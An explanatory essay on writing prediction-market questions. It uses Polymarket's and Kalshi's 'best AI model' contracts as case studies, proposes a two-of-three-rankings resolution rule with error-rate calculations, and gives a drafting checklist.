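Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* is a good contract to rewrite because its rule closes several gaps but leaves others open. The rule runs to about 220 words and covers ties, outages and the leaderboard setting to use. Traders choose among 15 companies. Soon after the market opened in June 2026, traders priced Anthropic at 67%, Google at 15% and OpenAI at 11%.

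### The Polymarket rule, clause by clause

The winner is the company that owns the top model on Arena's text leaderboard, which depends on visitors' votes. The headline is much broader than this criterion. Arena (2026) describes the leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and none of the top ten models came from OpenAI, although its GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that traders in an October version of the contract gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance. Someone who saw only the headline might think these traders had written off OpenAI's models, when they had only predicted that Arena's voters would prefer another company's.

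The contract uses the ranking with "style control" off. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, built this setting to separate a model's style from its substance. The setting adjusts scores for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. When it is off, a model can raise its score by formatting its answers attractively. Arena's default view has it on, so a trader who doesn't change the setting will follow the wrong ranking. Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* used the adjusted scores instead.

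The resolver checks the leaderboard once, at noon Eastern Time on December 31. Models are ordered by rank, then by unrounded score, then by company name. The highest score practically always wins, because Arena's raw rank follows the score. If Arena went back to letting statistically similar models share a rank, the highest scorer would still rank first, and its unrounded score would break any tie. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model*, a listing of an earlier contract, used the score alone and was easier to follow.

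If the leaderboard is down at noon, the market stays open and resolves on the first check after it returns, however long that takes. If the leaderboard is permanently unavailable, the market resolves on "another resolution source", which the rule doesn't name.

### Kalshi's coding contract

Kalshi has a similar contract based on LiveBench, a set of benchmarks whose operator regularly rewrites the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* terms, a company wins if its model has the highest coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date, and later revisions don't count. The web address is not part of the binding terms, so LiveBench could move its site without affecting the contract.

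Kalshi splits the dollar if companies tie. In a three-way tie, each of the three Yes contracts pays 33 cents and each No contract pays 67. Polymarket had its own LiveBench contract for the end of 2025, which in a tie gave the whole dollar to the company first in alphabetical order. Splitting is fairer, but a contract's price then includes part of the chance of a tie, so it no longer exactly matches the chance of winning outright.

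The Kalshi terms contain no outcome for a company without a contract. If such a company wins, all nine listed contracts fall to zero, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August. That was a realistic possibility, since a model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place with 82.47 points, about 3.5 behind the leader. A panel of eight forecasters gave unlisted companies a 9.5% chance of winning.

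If the panel was right, the nine Yes prices should have added up to about 90 cents. Rescaling them to 100% would give each company's chance of winning if a listed company wins, rather than its overall chance. It would raise the panel's 35.0% for Anthropic to 38.7%.

Polymarket's 15 outcomes don't include "Other" either, and the June prices added up to slightly more than 100%, which left no room for an unlisted winner. Other Polymarket contracts handle this better. One in Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* has outcomes for "Other" and "None in 2026". A related set of contracts in Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model* includes placeholders such as "Company B", which Polymarket could presumably rename if a new competitor appeared.

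### Six awkward cases

*The leaderboard changes its name or closes.* Arena dropped the name LMArena and moved to a new address in January 2026, before the market opened, but the June rule still has the old name and address. Any sensible resolver will follow the move. If Arena closed in December, the resolver would have to choose a new source, probably after seeing which company each possible source favoured. The rule also doesn't specify how long an outage must last before it counts as permanent.

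*Two companies are in a statistical tie.* The rule always produces a winner, even if the lead is a fraction of a point. On November 22, the top model in Arena's software category led by one point. With that lead, a model wins 50.1% of its battles, and each model would need over 900,000 votes for the difference to be statistically significant. On the overall leaderboard, Google was 15 points ahead of second-place Meta, a lead that needs only about 4,000 votes per model to be significant.

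If an unreleased model is ranked first, the rule counts it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a company list a model before release if the company publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks of the score's publication. A model listed on December 20 could be first at noon on December 31 and then miss its January 3 deadline. Arena would remove it, but Polymarket would probably have already paid the winners.

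*Another company absorbs the developer.* SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and Polymarket's June list includes xAI but not SpaceX. Under a literal reading of the rule, a win for xAI's Grok would count for SpaceX, so no listed company would win. That reading would also prevent Google from ever winning, because Alphabet owns it, so a resolver would almost certainly pay the traders who bet on xAI. The winner would be much harder to decide if one listed company bought another.

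*The winner is a fine-tuned version of another firm's model.* Fifth place on LiveBench went to a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that Abacus.AI had trained further. The original was ninth, with 81.45 points. If a model like this led Arena, traders could argue that it belonged to Abacus.AI, which released it, or to Moonshot, which did most of the development. Polymarket lists only Moonshot, so the choice would decide whether any listed company won.

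*Votes surge on the last day.* The noon standings count, whatever caused them. For a model with 5,000 votes that has won half its battles against evenly matched opponents, about 225 extra wins would raise its score by 15 points. Those votes might come from a manipulator or from fans responding to an announcement. The rule has no provision for votes that Arena later removes. New listings can also change the result. Arena added two models to the text leaderboard on December 31, 2025, for example. A model added an hour after the noon check wouldn't count.

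The rule therefore clearly settles the tie, the unreleased model and the surge, though perhaps not in the way the asker wanted. It leaves the resolver to decide cases involving a closed leaderboard, a merger of two listed companies or a fine-tuned model.

### An improved version

The rewritten question, for the end of 2027, adds two rankings based on benchmarks so that Arena's voters alone can't decide the result. One is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The other comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

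> Which company's public AI model will lead two of three rankings for 2027?
>
> This question is meant to find out which company has developed the most capable general-purpose AI model that the public can use at the end of 2027. The resolver uses that purpose to settle cases the rules leave open, but never to override a rule.
>
> 1. The outcomes are Alibaba (Qwen), Anthropic (Claude), DeepSeek (DeepSeek), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse), Moonshot (Kimi), OpenAI (GPT), xAI including SpaceX (Grok), Other company, and No clear leader.
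> 2. A model from a family named in brackets counts for the company listed with that family, whoever owns the company. Any other model counts for the company that released it.
> 3. A model is eligible only if any adult in the United States can use it on December 31, 2027, free or at a published price, without individual approval. A model that one organisation made by further training another's weights is not eligible.
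> 4. The sources are Arena's overall text leaderboard, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, each in its publisher's default view. A ranking remains a source if its publisher renames, moves or updates it.
> 5. The resolver saves each ranking in a public archive at 17:00 UTC on January 11, 18 and 25 and February 1 and 8, 2028. If a ranking is down, the resolver uses the first copy available within 48 hours, or skips that reading if there is none. Later corrections do not change a saved reading.
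> 6. The resolver ignores ineligible models and scores marked preliminary. A company leads a reading if its best remaining model is ahead of every other company's by at least 10 points on Arena, or at least 1 point on either of the other rankings.
> 7. A company wins a ranking by leading at least three readings. The question resolves to the company that wins at least two rankings, or to "Other company" if that company is not listed. If no company wins two, the question resolves to "No clear leader".
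> 8. A ranking with fewer than three readings drops out. If two or more rankings drop out, the platform annuls the question.
> 9. Until December 1, 2027, the author may add dated rules for cases not covered here, but may not change an answer these rules already give.

The readings are in January and February because new models take time to appear in rankings. Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its web development leaderboard on September 5, 2026, but not to its text leaderboard until September 11. A model released in late December 2027 should therefore have time to appear, but one released in January won't count.

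A ten-point lead on Arena is about two standard errors if each model has 10,000 votes. The one-point margin on Epoch AI's index is much weaker evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 on that index (interval 152.5 to 163.0) and Gemini 3 Flash scored 150.7 (146.1 to 157.9), so their intervals overlap even though the scores are 4.4 points apart. If the rule required intervals that don't overlap, Epoch's index would rarely have a leader.

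| Case | Answer under the new rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard renamed or closed | A new name changes nothing. If one ranking closes, the same company must win the other two | Two rankings close, and the platform annuls the question |
| Statistical tie | Nobody leads that reading | A lead of 9.9 points counts for nothing |
| Unreleased model on top | The resolver skips it | A model is briefly unavailable on December 31 |
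| xAI absorbed by SpaceX | Grok counts for xAI | Two listed companies release a model together |
| Fine-tuned model on top | The resolver skips it | The developer doesn't disclose whose weights it used |
| Surge of votes on the last day | It changes at most one of Arena's five readings | Rigged votes from early January stay in the score |

A leading model has been briefly unavailable before. According to 商傳媒, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. A similar suspension over the New Year would exclude a model that might be the best. The rule could instead accept any model available for at least seven days in December, but that would include models withdrawn for good.

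### How much three sources help

Suppose each of three sources gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A two-of-three rule goes wrong when exactly two sources are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

That is much better than the 10% error rate of a single source. If both sources are wrong, they may also name different companies, since there are many to choose from. The rewritten question then resolves to "No clear leader" instead of the wrong company.

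AI rankings probably share some of their errors. Their publishers often test the same versions of models, and a developer that trains its models on popular kinds of benchmark problem can improve its position on several rankings at once. Let *c* be the chance that something misleads all three sources together, and let *e* be each source's chance of an independent error the rest of the time. The rule's error rate is then

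*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³)

The table keeps each source's total error rate at 10% and changes how much of it is shared.

| Chance of a shared error (*c*) | Error rate of the two-of-three rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |

If half of each source's errors are shared, the rule is wrong twice as often as the simple calculation suggests. A writer should therefore look for sources that could fail for different reasons. Arena's votes and a benchmark index are a better pair than two indexes that include the same tests. (Epoch AI's index and the Artificial Analysis index may be too similar in this respect, which is the main weakness of the rewritten question.)

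Two of three isn't always the right number. On questions about whether something has happened, sources often miss real events but seldom report false ones. With the error rates from the earlier leaderboard example, and again assuming independence, the choice looks like this:

| Rule for a Yes | Misses a real event | Reports a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One named source | 30% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 5.9% |
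| Two of three | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| All three | 65.7% | Almost never |

For a question on whether any model will reach a given level, it is usually best to resolve yes if any one of the three sources shows that level, unless someone can easily manipulate the weakest source. For a question about rankings, requiring a majority of the sources to agree makes more sense, because every source has a leader.

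### What the longer rule costs

The rewritten question is about two-thirds longer than the original, so some people will forecast without reading it all and others will skip the question. The trading figures don't show how large this effect is. The original contract had drawn only 89 traders and about $10,000 despite its simple headline, while Polymarket's LiveBench contract for 2025 drew 1,654 traders and $852,000. Interest in the subject, the time left and the money already in a market probably matter more than the question's length.

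Resolution is also slower, so traders would get their money in February instead of at the New Year. The resolver has to save and check 15 rankings, which would take an hour at four minutes each. Metaculus's usual limit is 15 minutes.

The new clauses also create problems. A publisher might hide December's models from its default view when their successors come out in January. Meta might stop using the name Muse. Forecasters also have to estimate how often the three rankings will disagree, and that estimate gives the asker little information about who has the best model.

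A single source is better when its figure is what the asker wants to know, as with a share price, or when it is much more accurate than the alternatives. If the best source is wrong 3% of the time and two others are each wrong 20% of the time, a two-of-three rule is wrong 5% of the time, even if their errors are independent. For short questions with little money at stake, the extra work of using several sources is rarely worthwhile.

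Someone who only wants to know which company will top Arena can keep most of Polymarket's rule. The headline should be "Which company will be first on Arena's text leaderboard?" The rule should give the current address, exclude preliminary scores and add an "Other" outcome. If an outage has not ended after a 14-day wait, the rule should use the last archived ranking from before noon on December 31. These changes would fix most of the faults in about the same number of words.

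### A checklist

1. State the purpose in one sentence, and make sure the headline is no broader than the rule.
2. Name the source's publisher, page, version and settings.
3. Give separate dates for the event and for reading the source.
4. Provide an outcome for an unlisted winner and for no winner.
5. Decide whom a model counts for after a merger or further training by another company.
6. Compare the cost of moving the source with the money that someone could win by doing so.
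7. Set a time limit for outages, and name what replaces a source that closes.
8. Name the resolver, estimate how long the work will take and bar the resolver from trading.
9. Ask someone else to resolve six awkward cases using only the text.

### A companion question on annulment

Even a question that passes these checks may end in annulment. Gil suggests asking forecasters for the chance of that in a second question. For the rewritten contract, it could read:

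> Will the platform annul "Which company's public AI model will lead two of three rankings for 2027?" This question resolves Yes if the platform annuls the quoted question by March 31, 2028, or has not announced its result by then. Otherwise, this question resolves No.

Counting a late result as Yes means that this question always has an answer, so nobody should need to annul it too.

The two forecasts together put limits on how much annulment could distort the main one. Let *r* be the forecast for a company on the main question, which forecasters make on the assumption that the question survives, and let *A* be the chance of annulment. The chance that the company would have won if annulment were impossible lies between

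*r*(1 − *A*) and *r*(1 − *A*) + *A*

The lower limit applies if the company would have won none of the annulled cases, and the upper limit applies if it would have won all of them. If *r* is 40% and *A* is 4%, the range is 38.4% to 42.4%, and a reader can ignore the problem. If *A* is 30%, the range is 28% to 58%, and the author should probably rewrite the question before anyone relies on it.

Gil objects that companion questions could double the number of questions on a platform. A platform can add them only to questions that run for more than a year, depend on a source that might close, or will inform an expensive decision.
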